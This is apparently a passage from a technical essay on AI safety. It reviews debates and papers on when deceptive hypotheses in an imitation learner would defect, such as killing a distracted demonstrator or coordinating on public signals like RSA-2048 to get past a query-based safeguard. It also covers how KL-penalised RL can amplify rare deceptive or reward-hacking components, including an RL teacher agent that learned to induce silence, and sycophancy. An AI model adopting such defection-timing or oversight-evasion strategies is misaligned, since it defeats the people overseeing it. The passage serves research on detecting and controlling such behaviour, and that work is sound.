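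Koen Holtman replied with a case in which policies with different goals take the same first step. Each deceptive policy has its own reward function, but all of them predict that the demonstrator will smash the agent with a hammer if it misbehaves. They imitate the demonstrator until the demonstrator is distracted, then all choose to kill the demonstrator, and their actions diverge only after that. Holtman supposed that there were $10^{10}$ policies of equal weight and that $\alpha$, the threshold for joining the leading set, was $10^{-4}$. The set can then hold only 10,000 policies, so the honest one is almost certainly outside it and the imitator kills the demonstrator. With $\alpha = 10^{-11}$, every policy is in the set and the imitator asks the demonstrator instead.

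Holtman's example weakens Cohen's point about different outputs, since disabling oversight would help with many goals. It also shows that elimination penalizes a defection only if it fails. Once the demonstrator is dead, queries return no action, and treating this as data gradually eliminates every policy that didn't predict permanent inaction, but only after the deceptive policies have achieved their shared first aim.

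### Counting the opportunities

Christiano thought competent deceptive hypotheses would avoid defecting at the same moment as many others. If the learner is 99.99% likely to ask at the most tempting moment, it is better to defect at a less important one with a small chance of discovery. Cohen answered that competition can destroy value for everyone involved, as when firms drive their profits to zero. Christiano replied that those firms have no other market to enter, while the hypotheses are more like firms choosing among more countries than there are firms, where a crowded country is a worse place to sell.

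Christiano then made a counting argument. Suppose the learner can make at most a billion queries and faces a billion competent deceptive hypotheses whose gains are its losses. It must lose at least the value of the billionth-best opportunity. Otherwise, the learner made no query at one of the billion best opportunities, and some hypothesis failed to take it. If the learner queries at random, two billion hypotheses are enough for a similar result. At least one of the two billion best opportunities must have at most a 50% chance of a query, so the learner loses at least half the value of the two-billionth-best. Christiano called these arguments "not totally formal", partly because they don't establish that a single hypothesis has little influence on when the learner queries.

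Cohen answered that the players move first. The learner queries when a leading hypothesis defects, rather than choosing a billion moments to guard in advance, so every opportunity is guarded while the honest hypothesis stays in the leading set. Under this rule, a single leading hypothesis that puts all its probability on a different action makes a query certain, and further defections don't change that. A player is therefore no safer defecting when few others do than when many do. This removes Christiano's reason for players to spread out, but also Cohen's reason for them to gather at the best moments, because a player that expects a query gains nothing by defecting at any moment.

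The counting argument is stronger if the learner eventually has to stop asking. With a budget of three queries and four players that defect at different times, the fourth succeeds. Each player would want to be last, and Cohen asked which would volunteer to go first. If they all wait for the same final moment, one query stops them all and most of the budget remains. Cohen thought a player could then only hope that others would defect early and that the operators would quietly raise $\alpha$ after the billionth query. So the danger Christiano describes depends partly on whether the operators keep allowing queries. Cohen cared about the long-run percentage of steps that need a query and was willing to count a long enough delay as a success.

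Players could still spread out without any volunteers. If a million players each choose one of a million moments at random, about 63% of the moments will have at least one defection, and the learner would have to make roughly 632,000 queries. The players might choose at random if they are unsure of the budget and of one another's plans. Neither Cohen nor Christiano worked out what players with this uncertainty would do.

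Early elimination also weakens plans that combine both patterns. In Christiano's earlier example with $N$ decisions, every bad hypothesis supports one shared catastrophe and also raises a false alarm on a decision of its own. Cohen pointed out that these false alarms gradually eliminate the bad hypotheses, so about half are gone if the catastrophic decision comes halfway through. The learner still needs a query at each step, but a mixture that samples its outputs would be safer at that point than at the start.

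### Hypotheses that cooperate

Evan Hubinger asked why deceptive hypotheses couldn't solve this coordination problem. Cohen replied that they have no causal contact, and that a third hypothesis benefits from any pair's cooperation whether or not it contributes. Such free riders certainly exist among the hypotheses, because someone could write one down. Cooperators would therefore have to help free riders too, which Cohen considered a bad move under any decision theory. Some decision theories do allow agents that reason alike to cooperate without contact, but the versions Cohen had seen make one agent's cooperation depend on the other's. That condition can't exclude free riders here, since exhausting the query budget helps every remaining deceptive hypothesis.

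Hubinger answered that someone could write down cooperators just as easily, whether or not their decision theory is reasonable. He expected them to outlast the free riders and defect together once the honest hypothesis had dropped out of the leading set. Cohen objected that free riders would get at least as large a share of the gains, like people who eat the fruit on public trees before it ripens. Cohen also thought that if cooperators don't arise naturally from simple programs, the extra code would greatly reduce their prior weight.

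How much that extra code matters depends on how much weight deceptive hypotheses start with. A disposition to cooperate that takes 30 more bits to describe reduces a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about a billion. If the deceptive hypotheses without it start with $2^{20}$ times the honest hypothesis's weight, the cooperators have only about 0.1% of the honest hypothesis's weight. Cohen's objection is weakest in the case that worries Christiano most, a starting ratio of $2^{100}$, which he considered a serious possibility, because the cooperators would still outweigh the honest hypothesis by a factor of $2^{70}$.

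Outlasting impatient deceptive hypotheses doesn't help patient ones against the honest hypothesis. Suppose the impatient ones have 90% of the weight, the patient ones 9% and the honest one 1%. After the impatient ones defect and disappear, the patient ones have 90% and the honest one 10%. The ratio between them is still nine to one, and the honest hypothesis is now more likely to be in the leading set. Cohen similarly replied to Hubinger that the honest hypothesis never drops out if $\alpha$ is low enough, and drops out early anyway if $\alpha$ is too high. This reply assumes realizability. Without it, patient deceptive hypotheses could gain on the honest one while they wait.

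A commenter, Ofer, suggested that partly shared goals could make bargaining unnecessary. A deceptive hypothesis might prefer to let another seize control than to try itself, with a 0.1% chance of succeeding and a 99.9% chance of ending the experiment. If it values another's success at 1% of its own, a certain success for the other is worth ten times as much as its own 0.1% chance. Cohen agreed that this was possible but expected hypotheses that reason this way to have little weight. To an agent in one simulated world, a universe controlled by an unrelated agent probably has almost no value.

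Even players with identical goals might not make sacrifices. If the learner can make a billion queries, an early defection uses up only one of them, so a player that considers only its own effect would rather take the 0.1% chance of success. The sacrifice makes sense if the player expects many similar players to make the same choice and counts their combined effect. Ofer's suggestion therefore removes the conflict over who should win but doesn't fully solve the public-good problem.

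Christiano described another route to cooperation in a comment on Cohen's 2021 post *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. If the simulated civilisations that try to influence the universal prior have a large advantage over honest hypotheses, they mainly compete with one another. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that they would bargain early in their history and use only the resources needed to dominate the posterior collectively. Since they never meet or learn whether their efforts worked, each would have to infer what the others would accept by reasoning alone. Such a bargain could lead them to give the same output as well as defect at the same moment, which would remove the protection that Cohen expected from their different goals.

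### Obvious moments and public signals

Deceptive hypotheses could defect together without agreeing to if one moment stood out to all of them. Every hypothesis in a mixture receives the same history, so a signal in the data reaches all of them at once. Hubinger listed signals that a model with access to internet text could check, including the year, whether anyone had factored RSA-2048 (a very large number published as a challenge to codebreakers) and whether other models were defecting. He was explaining how a deceptive model could choose when in training or deployment to defect, but the same signals could synchronise many hypotheses.

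Deceptive hypotheses that wait for a public signal could still differ in which signal they use. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* describes a related difficulty for people who each deploy an AI agent. Even if they agree on what counts as a good outcome, several combinations of agents may achieve it, and they have to settle on one. If deceptive hypotheses with a total weight of 10% divide evenly among ten equally obvious signals, each signal triggers hypotheses with a total weight of only 1%. A simplicity prior would make the division less even, because a hypothesis whose signal takes three fewer bits to describe gets eight times the weight of an otherwise identical one. Hypotheses with a signal written into their code would therefore cluster on simple signals without any strategic reasoning.

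How much a deceptive hypothesis gains by defecting at the same moment as others depends on how the system chooses its output. If the system samples from the mixture, a hypothesis with 0.01% of the weight has the same chance of producing its preferred output whether or not others defect too. If the system takes the most probable output, that hypothesis has almost no chance alone. Simultaneous defection then helps it more, but also requires more agreement, because others must support the same output at the same time.

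Hypotheses can also fail together without any strategic interaction between them, for reasons such as a flaw in the training method that produced them all. Hubinger thought there was strong evidence that models from the same training process behave alike, and expected them to become more alike as networks grow.

### Related formal models

Cohen and colleagues compare the case where many rival hypotheses disagree with the true one at once to the case where they disagree one at a time, but take the timing as given. They suggest starting with a run of consecutive demonstrations, which raises the true hypothesis's weight quickly in the first case but only slowly in the second. The run doesn't help if most hypotheses behave alike throughout it, as patient deceptive ones would.

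Research on prediction with expert advice comes closer to a game. A forecaster combines several experts' predictions and reduces the weight of those that were wrong. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) studies a malicious expert that decides in each round whether to tell the truth. The standard method of multiplying weights down after errors cannot resist this expert, but an adaptive version is asymptotically optimal for the forecaster. *Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System* (2020) finds that under logarithmic loss, a malicious expert gains much more from false reports than it loses in credibility. However, an expert that loses only part of its weight can lie again, while a deceptive hypothesis that gave the true outcome zero probability is eliminated. Both papers also consider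 only one malicious expert, so they don't address coordination.

*No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) studies how to design algorithms that predict well and also reward honest reports when several self-interested experts each want the forecaster to select them as often as possible. These experts have a continuing reason to protect their reputations. A deceptive hypothesis that needs to succeed only once lacks that reason, so incentives designed for these experts might have little effect on it.

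Kalai and colleagues avoid the question by allowing the unsafe models to behave in any way at all. Suppose there are five models and consensus sampling relies on the three lowest probabilities they give each output. The guarantee holds if at least three models are safe, even if the other two coordinate perfectly. If three models are unsafe and always produce the same harmful sentence, each round outputs that sentence with a probability of about one third. The theorem therefore assumes a limit on how many models can share a failure, and assumes nothing about their motives.

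None of these results settles the 2021 debate. The papers on malicious and strategic experts don't include a learner that can accept a penalty to query a demonstrator, and the papers on querying and consensus don't model how deceptive hypotheses would choose when to defect. Claims about whether these hypotheses would defect at the same moment or at different times still rest on informal arguments about their goals, their prior weights and how they would reason about one another.

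## How reward optimisation can select a rare component

When a mixture samples its outputs, a component with a weight of one in a million produces only about one conversation in a million. Training on rewards raises the probability of outputs that score well, even if they were rare to begin with, so it can make such a component common.

Developers typically train a base model to predict text and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts the model towards outputs that earn a high reward. Rewards measure what developers want only imperfectly, so developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

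$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)=\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\ln\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\xi(\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, meaning everything the model outputs in one episode, $\pi$ is the trained model, and $\xi$ is the base model. RL maximises the average reward minus $\lambda$ times the divergence, so each nat of divergence lowers the objective by as much as losing $\lambda$ units of reward.

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models used a penalty of this kind. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) still calls it a key ingredient in training models to reason, but the training method in *Aryabhata 2* (2026) leaves it out to save memory.

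### What it costs to follow one component

Suppose the base model is a posterior mixture in which a component $D$ has weight $\epsilon$. As in the proof of the log-loss bound, the mixture gives every trajectory at least $\epsilon$ times the probability that $D$ gives it, so $D(\tau)/\xi(\tau)$ is at most $1/\epsilon$. If the trained model copies $D$ exactly, its divergence from the base model is therefore

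$$\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,\xi)=\sum_\tau D(\tau)\ln\frac{D(\tau)}{\xi(\tau)}\le \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

A policy that follows a component with 1% of the weight has a KL divergence from the mixture of at most 4.6 nats. For a component with a weight of $2^{-20}$, the limit is 13.9 nats. These limits apply to the whole trajectory, however long it is. Over 1,000 tokens, 4.6 nats averages less than 0.005 nats per token.

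Most of the penalty comes from the first token where $D$ and the other components disagree, because that token shifts the base model's own weights to $D$. If the weights stayed at 99 to 1, the penalty for the 20-step harmful plan from the earlier example would be 20 × 4.6 = 92 nats.

The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(\tau)\propto \xi(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\lambda}$$

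In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. If every trajectory from $D$ scores $\Delta$ more than every other trajectory, this update multiplies the ratio of $D$'s weight to the weight of all other trajectories by $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$.

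| Weight in the base model | Maximum cost of following it | Weight if $\Delta = 5\lambda$ | Weight if $\Delta = 10\lambda$ | Weight if $\Delta = 15\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 nats | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| $2^{-20}$ | 13.9 nats | 0.014% | 2.1% | 76% |

A strict enough penalty can therefore hold back a very rare component. But *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that no fixed KL penalty stops the model from concentrating on a single strategy once the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to $\lambda$. Because of the direction of the divergence, the trained model is penalised for producing outputs that the base model rarely produces, but not for dropping outputs that the base model often produces. *ARMOR* (2026) describes how a model can collapse onto a few "shortcut" behaviours with little penalty if the reference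 model already contains them.

The formula describes the best policy under the penalty, but training may never reach it. RL usually learns from outputs that the model samples, and a behaviour with a probability of one in a million may not appear in any of them.

### Picking the best of n samples

A developer can also apply a reward without further training by drawing $n$ answers from the base model and keeping the highest-scoring one. If a 1% component's answers always outscore the others, it supplies the output 63% of the time with $n = 100$, as in the earlier example, and 95% of the time with $n = 300$.

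*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ on the divergence of this procedure from the base model, which is about 3.6 nats for 100 samples. An ideal RL policy could raise the same component from 1% to 63% with a divergence of only 2.3 nats, by changing only the components' shares. A small divergence is therefore weak evidence that a rare component has stayed rare.

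### Simple behaviour in new situations

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* applies the inequality to a mixture over all programs, weighted by length. In this setting, trusted humans choose the first actions, and the mixture learns to imitate them. An agent then takes over and maximises a utility function $U$, subject to a limit on its total divergence from the imitator over its lifetime. Cohen and colleagues assume that $U$ is flawed enough that near-maximal utility is dangerous, for example because the surest way to achieve it is to stop humans from interfering with the reward.

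The theorem concerns unprecedented events. An event is any property that a history can have, such as the next action being likely to send an email to the White House. Suppose that an event $E$ has just happened for the first time. For any target value $v$ below the best achievable one, some policy beats the target while its divergence from the imitator is at most

$$\Delta_{\text{bits}} = K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(x))+d \ \text{ bits}$$

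where $K$ is the length of the shortest program, $\xi(x)$ is the probability that the mixture gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant. The proof constructs a component that behaves this way:

1. Take any hypothesis and add a clause that makes it pursue $U$ once $E$ has happened.
2. The clause adds at most $\Delta_{\text{bits}}$ bits, so the new hypothesis starts with at least $2^{-\Delta_{\text{bits}}}$ of the original's weight.
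3. The two hypotheses make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so the data leaves this ratio alone.
4. The same construction works for every hypothesis. At least $2^{-\Delta_{\text{bits}}}$ of the total weight therefore belongs to hypotheses that now pursue $U$, and following them costs at most $\Delta_{\text{bits}}$ bits.

Some deceptive hypotheses contain a line of code that makes them defect. If that line takes 40 bits (an invented figure), these hypotheses hold about a trillionth of the mixture's weight. An imitator that samples its actions from the mixture would almost never follow them, but an agent with a lifetime budget of 28 nats could follow them with certainty.

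The third term accounts for the number $v\,\xi(x)$, which determines when the search for a good policy stops. Rounding this number keeps its description short. Even if the history had a probability of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, writing down the exponent would take only about 30 bits plus some overhead.

The imitator can't rule out this behaviour because it has no data on what the humans do after $E$, and its prior favours simple possibilities. "Maximise $U$ from now on" is simple if $U$ is simple, for example if $U$ is the sum of rewards.

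More human data helps very little. It makes the remaining unprecedented events more complex, but the complexity of the simplest one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching step $T$ is an unprecedented event, and a simple one if $T$ has a short description, as $10^{100}$ does. If nothing is urgent, the agent can imitate humans until such an event occurs and use none of its budget before then.

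Cohen and colleagues also show that a limit on total variation distance, which compares probabilities by their differences instead of their ratios, would be worse. Under such a limit, only actions that maximise expected utility become more likely, even if the base policy copies the humans perfectly. A KL limit at least rules out any action to which the base policy gives zero probability.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists within the budget, but an agent would still have to be capable enough to find it.

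### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To look for a similar effect in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and was also the base policy for the KL limit. After each student reply, a separate sentiment model scored how positive the reply was from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

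The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, but it either prevented the agent from learning anything or became negligible once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward. They then built a policy that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole episode, and gradually raised this budget from zero to 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments with 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of the four because its agent learned to earn much less reward than the others.

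The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent turns are short, so many more of them fit into an episode. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early in the episode to establish mutual silence, which then continued with little further use of the budget. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more turns. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the agent to change the spacing or reliably keep the student silent, but the agent still used nearly all of it to move towards silence.

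GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the less optimised teacher. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first teacher in each pair won.

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

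The researchers then retrained the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total divergence budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the divergence per token is low, and the researchers advise developers to track the total divergence.

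A policy that follows a component with a weight of one in 22,000 has a KL divergence of at most ten nats from the mixture. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations collected for training would have a teacher who keeps answering a student's remarks with silence. They infer that the base model gives this behaviour a higher probability than the process that produced its training data does, which is what they would expect from an imitator that can't rule out simple behaviour.

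The experiment doesn't directly validate the theory, and the paper says both the base model and the RL process were too weak for that. Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator. Silence is simple and probably earns the maximum reward, but it isn't simple because it's optimal, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple. It also doesn't show that silence was a separate component. A single rule that gives silence a small probability at first, and a large one once the conversation has gone quiet, would produce the same results.

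As a remedy, the paper proposes measuring divergence from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's cautious imitator, which acts only when its leading hypotheses agree. As long as the true hypothesis is among them, the limit is at least as strict as one measured from the demonstrator, and any action the demonstrator would never take makes the divergence infinite. When the leading hypotheses disagree, however, there may be no policy within the limit, and the agent has to stop and ask a human. Staying close to human behaviour could also restrict how far the agent surpasses people. Nobody yet knows a practical way to approximate this imitator, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a group of models where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant hypotheses.

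### When reward raises a component and when it lowers it

A deceptive component's weight before RL therefore doesn't establish how much it will matter afterwards. A component with a weight of one in a million could become dominant if its behaviour scores well, for instance because it exploits a flaw in the reward. Conversely, the same formula implies that if the component's outputs score $5\lambda$ less than the honest ones, its weight falls from 1% to about 0.007%.

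Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief, shows both effects. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) used public reward models to score, for each of many prompts, 64 answers that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of $n$ samples made sycophancy increasingly common on those prompts as $n$ grew, and increasingly rare on the others.

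A component's average score doesn't always determine whether its weight rises or falls, because the exponential gives great influence to rare, very high scores. Suppose honest outputs always score 1, while a component's outputs score 10 in one case out of 100 and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 10$, the component's weight relative to the honest outputs falls by 8%. With $\lambda = 1$, it rises about 81-fold, so a component that started at 1% of the mixture would end at 45%. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if extreme errors in the reward are common enough, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models measured in the paper didn't appear to have errors of this kind.

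Experiments with known components suggest that real training follows the formula only loosely. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (*Echo Chamber*, 2025) trained small language models from scratch on sets of mathematical solutions in recognisably different formats, then rewarded correct answers. Before this reward training, one model wrote 28% of its answers in the format of the TinyGSM dataset and 62% in the format of OpenMathInstruct1. Within one pass through the training questions, it wrote almost entirely in the TinyGSM format.

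With twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 data, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but RL made the model converge on the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and its accuracy fell. In a larger model, natural-language solutions started with the smallest share and became dominant. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some answers in a second format. Even at 0.01, though, the reward for one correct answer offsets 100 nats of KL divergence, more than the roughly 69 nats needed to select a component with a weight of $2^{-100}$. All the formats were far more common than that, so these experiments don't show that training would find such a component.

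Reward can also make a bad component rarer without removing it. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that with a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps some probability of bad outputs if the base model had any. Pushing that probability lower worsens the result on the training objective.

A deceptive component that matches the honest one in every rewarded episode earns the same reward, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change. If it does slightly better on ordinary tasks, RL could increase its weight on those tasks without ever sampling a critical moment. The formula treats each prompt separately, so whether the increase carries over to critical moments depends on how the network links its behaviour across contexts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests that such links exist in some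 cases, since RL that rewarded incorrect answers on narrow topics made models misaligned more broadly.

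## Average, single draw or best fit: three models of a trained network

Most of the calculations so far assume a system that keeps every hypothesis and averages their outputs. But training a neural network produces a single setting of its parameters. The training method is usually some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random parameters and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on small batches of examples. Researchers who describe this process in Bayesian terms disagree about how the trained network relates to the posterior. The network might compute the posterior average, be one hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, or be the MAP hypothesis, the one with the highest posterior weight.

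### The same 1% under each reading

Let $w(\nu \mid S)$ be the posterior weight of hypothesis $\nu$ after training data $S$, and let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the trained network gives to output $y$ on input $x$. The three readings are

$$q_{\text{average}}(y \mid x)=\sum_\nu w(\nu \mid S)\,\nu(y \mid x)$$

$$q_{\text{draw}}(y \mid x)=\hat\nu(y \mid x),\quad \text{with } \hat\nu \text{ drawn with probability } w(\hat\nu \mid S)$$

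$$q_{\text{best fit}}(y \mid x)=\nu^*(y \mid x),\quad \text{with } \nu^*=\arg\max_\nu w(\nu \mid S)$$

Suppose a deceptive hypothesis has 1% of the weight and an honest one has 99%, and the network meets 500 critical moments, each in a separate episode. If the network averages the hypotheses and samples its outputs, it in effect redraws a hypothesis in every episode, so it defects at least once with probability $1-0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%. If the network is instead a single draw, the hypothesis is drawn once, during training, and used in every episode.

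| Reading | Chance of at least one defection | Expected number of defections |
|---|---|---|
| Average, redrawn in each episode | 99.3% | 5 |
| Single draw | 1% (and then all 500) | 5 |
| Best fit, if the honest hypothesis is the mode | 0% | 0 |
| Best fit, if the deceptive hypothesis is the mode | 100% | 500 |

If one defection is enough for a catastrophe, the average is about 100 times as dangerous as the single draw. If the harms are survivable and add up, the two are equally bad in expectation. But a developer who withdraws the network after its first defection prevents 499 more if the single draw is deceptive, and only about four more with the average. The single draw is worse if a successful plot needs many copies of the network to act together, because all copies share the same draw.

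A hypothesis with 1% of the weight can still be the mode. If the honest 99% is split among 1,000 slightly different hypotheses with 0.099% each, the deceptive one has the highest individual weight, so the best fit is deceptive. The average and the single draw give the same results as before, since they depend only on the total honest weight. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) similarly argues that the probability of a posterior sample landing near a given setting of the network's parameters is proportional to the evidence for the whole region around it, so a random sample often does better on new data than the setting with the lowest training error.

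"Partial scheming" means something different under each reading. If the network is an average, partial scheming is a disposition of the network, and every copy has a small chance of defecting in every relevant conversation. If the network is a single draw, it is wholly deceptive or wholly honest, and the 1% measures the developer's uncertainty about which one training has produced. Only the population of networks from repeated training runs is partly deceptive. A best fit discards the 1%, so the network can be a partial schemer only if the winning hypothesis itself contains a rule to scheme in some contexts.

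The readings also call for different tests. If the network is an average, exposing a 1% deceptive component takes about 300 convincingly staged critical moments, as calculated earlier. If it is a single draw, one such moment is enough to classify it, but the next training run could produce a different kind of network, even on the same data.

### Hubinger and Kosoy on gradient descent

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Evan Hubinger argued that SGD is better modelled as taking the MAP hypothesis under some kind of simplicity prior. Exact Bayesian inference takes so much compute that, with any realistic amount, developers would rather run something more efficient. Hubinger accepted that SGD must be approximately Bayesian at some level but doubted that Bayesian error bounds would apply to it. A single best fit also doesn't provide the list of leading hypotheses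 that Cohen and colleagues' imitator needs.

Vanessa Kosoy saw no sharp division between the two. Kosoy expects any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian inference, in the sense that it needs few examples relative to some sufficiently rich prior. And if SGD finds the MAP hypothesis, running it many times from random starting points might also find the other leading hypotheses. On this point, Hubinger raised the correlation between networks from the same training process. If every run finds the same mode, repeating the runs doesn't yield any other hypotheses.

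Paul Christiano also compared searching for a network to searching for a MAP estimate. Kosoy answered that efficient algorithms can probably consider several hypotheses at once, because a deceptive hypothesis is itself an efficient algorithm and has to track both its own world and the one it is attacking.

Kosoy then suggested training a network to recognise this kind of ambiguity. The network would practise on artificial environments drawn from a simplicity prior, where mistakes are harmless, and would earn nothing for asking the user and

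$$1-(1-\delta)\max_i \frac{p_i+\epsilon}{q_i+\epsilon}$$

for making a prediction, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of outcome $i$ and $q_i$ is the true one. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, a perfect prediction earns 0.1, while giving 1% to an impossible outcome costs 8.9. A network that is unsure should therefore ask.

Hubinger objected that training on a reward doesn't guarantee a network that pursues it, because a deceptive network could earn the reward in training and defect once it recognised deployment. Kosoy replied that if the real world is effectively another draw from the same prior, the network has no way to recognise deployment. Hubinger thought that any competitive system would see enough of the real world to tell the difference. Kosoy concluded that their disagreement was about realizability. Hubinger agreed, under Kosoy's definition of the term, but seriously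 questioned whether such an assumption applies in practice.

### Comparing trained networks with the posterior

If SGD behaves like a single draw, then many training runs should produce each function about as often as the posterior would. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this on small networks. They used a prior $P(f)$ equal to the probability that a network with random parameters computes function $f$. For any function that fits the training data $S$ perfectly, the posterior is then

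$$P_B(f \mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. They compared this with $P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid S)$, the share of training runs that end at $f$.

In the main experiment, networks with two hidden layers learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images from the MNIST dataset. The researchers identified each network's function by its answers on 100 test images, which allows about $10^{30}$ different functions. They trained a million networks and drew a million samples from an approximation to the posterior.

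A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both samples, and for these functions the two probabilities usually agreed within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. The 913 functions found in both samples made up 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The researchers found similar correlations with other optimisers, with networks for images and text, and on three other datasets. They describe SGD as Bayesian "to first order", with smaller differences that depend on settings such as batch size.

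These results favour the single draw over a strict best fit, since the best fit would be the same function in every run. But they only loosely constrain how often training would produce a rare deceptive hypothesis. Agreement within a factor of ten would allow a function with 1% of the posterior to appear in 0.1% to 10% of training runs, and 2.3% of the runs ended at functions that never appeared among the million posterior samples. Two networks also count as the same function if they give the same answers on the 100 test images, however differently they behave at a critical moment.

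The approximation to the posterior is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) object in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that it doesn't directly apply to practical ones. They tested finite networks using another version of the single draw, repeatedly picking random parameters until a network fit the training data. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that this "guess and check" procedure is equivalent to one draw from the posterior.

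Guessing takes far too long with more than a few dozen training examples. Pakman and colleagues instead used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 parameters, each either 1 or −1, and some estimates took more than three weeks. For the simplest of three designs, the table gives the most common test accuracy among random networks that fit the training data perfectly, and the average accuracy after SGD. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

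| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, SGD | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 31.7% | 56.3% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 67.3% | 75.7% |

SGD was much better with 30 images, and its lead generally shrank with more data. Pakman and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed, since those that favoured SGD used at most 32 examples and those that favoured random networks used many more. However, SGD's lead grew slightly between 300 and 600 images in three of the six combinations of design and dataset.

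Alexander and colleagues prove that the difference can also depend on a network's shape. In matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, guess and check generalises no better than chance as the network gets wider, even though gradient descent is known to generalise well there. As the network gets deeper, guess and check generalises perfectly. So gradient descent can't in general be a posterior draw. It has an additional bias, which in these tests favours networks that do well on more data of the same kind. An honest and a deceptive network would both do well on such data, so the tests don't show which of them SGD is more likely to find.

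Scherlis and Belrose (2025) write in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that the claim that training samples from the posterior is "likely false for real-world neural networks". They find a weaker version plausible, in which SGD reaches each basin (a region of parameters around a group of good solutions) in proportion to its prior volume but doesn't sample fairly within it. They also estimate such volumes, and put the chance that random parameters would closely match the behaviour of Pythia 31M, a small language model, at about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. Networks that overfit their training data occupy smaller volumes than those that generalise well.

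This method could in principle compare the prior weights of an honest and a deceptive network, but an error of one part in a million in that exponent changes the estimate by a factor of 10^360. A factor of 100 is enough to separate a 1% component from a dominant one.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, describes Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings compute the same function, such as neural networks. Hoogland (2025) presents it in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* as a way to predict how AI systems generalise by relating their training data to their internal structure.

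Its main quantity is the learning coefficient, $\lambda$. Take a good solution and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the solution's. For small $\epsilon$,

$$V(\epsilon)\propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

approximately, so making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks the volume by a factor of $10^\lambda$. A solution with a small $\lambda$ keeps more of its volume and is in this sense simpler. If changing the parameters in any direction hurt performance, $\lambda$ would be half the number of parameters. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, estimate it at only 39.3 for TinyStories-33M, a language model with tens of millions of parameters.

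With $n$ training examples, the relevant tolerance is about $1/n$, so the posterior weight of a region falls roughly as $n^{-\lambda}$. Suppose an honest and a deceptive solution lie in different regions, fit the data equally well, and have coefficients $\lambda_H$ and $\lambda_D$. The ratio of deceptive to honest weight then changes with the amount of data, approximately in proportion to

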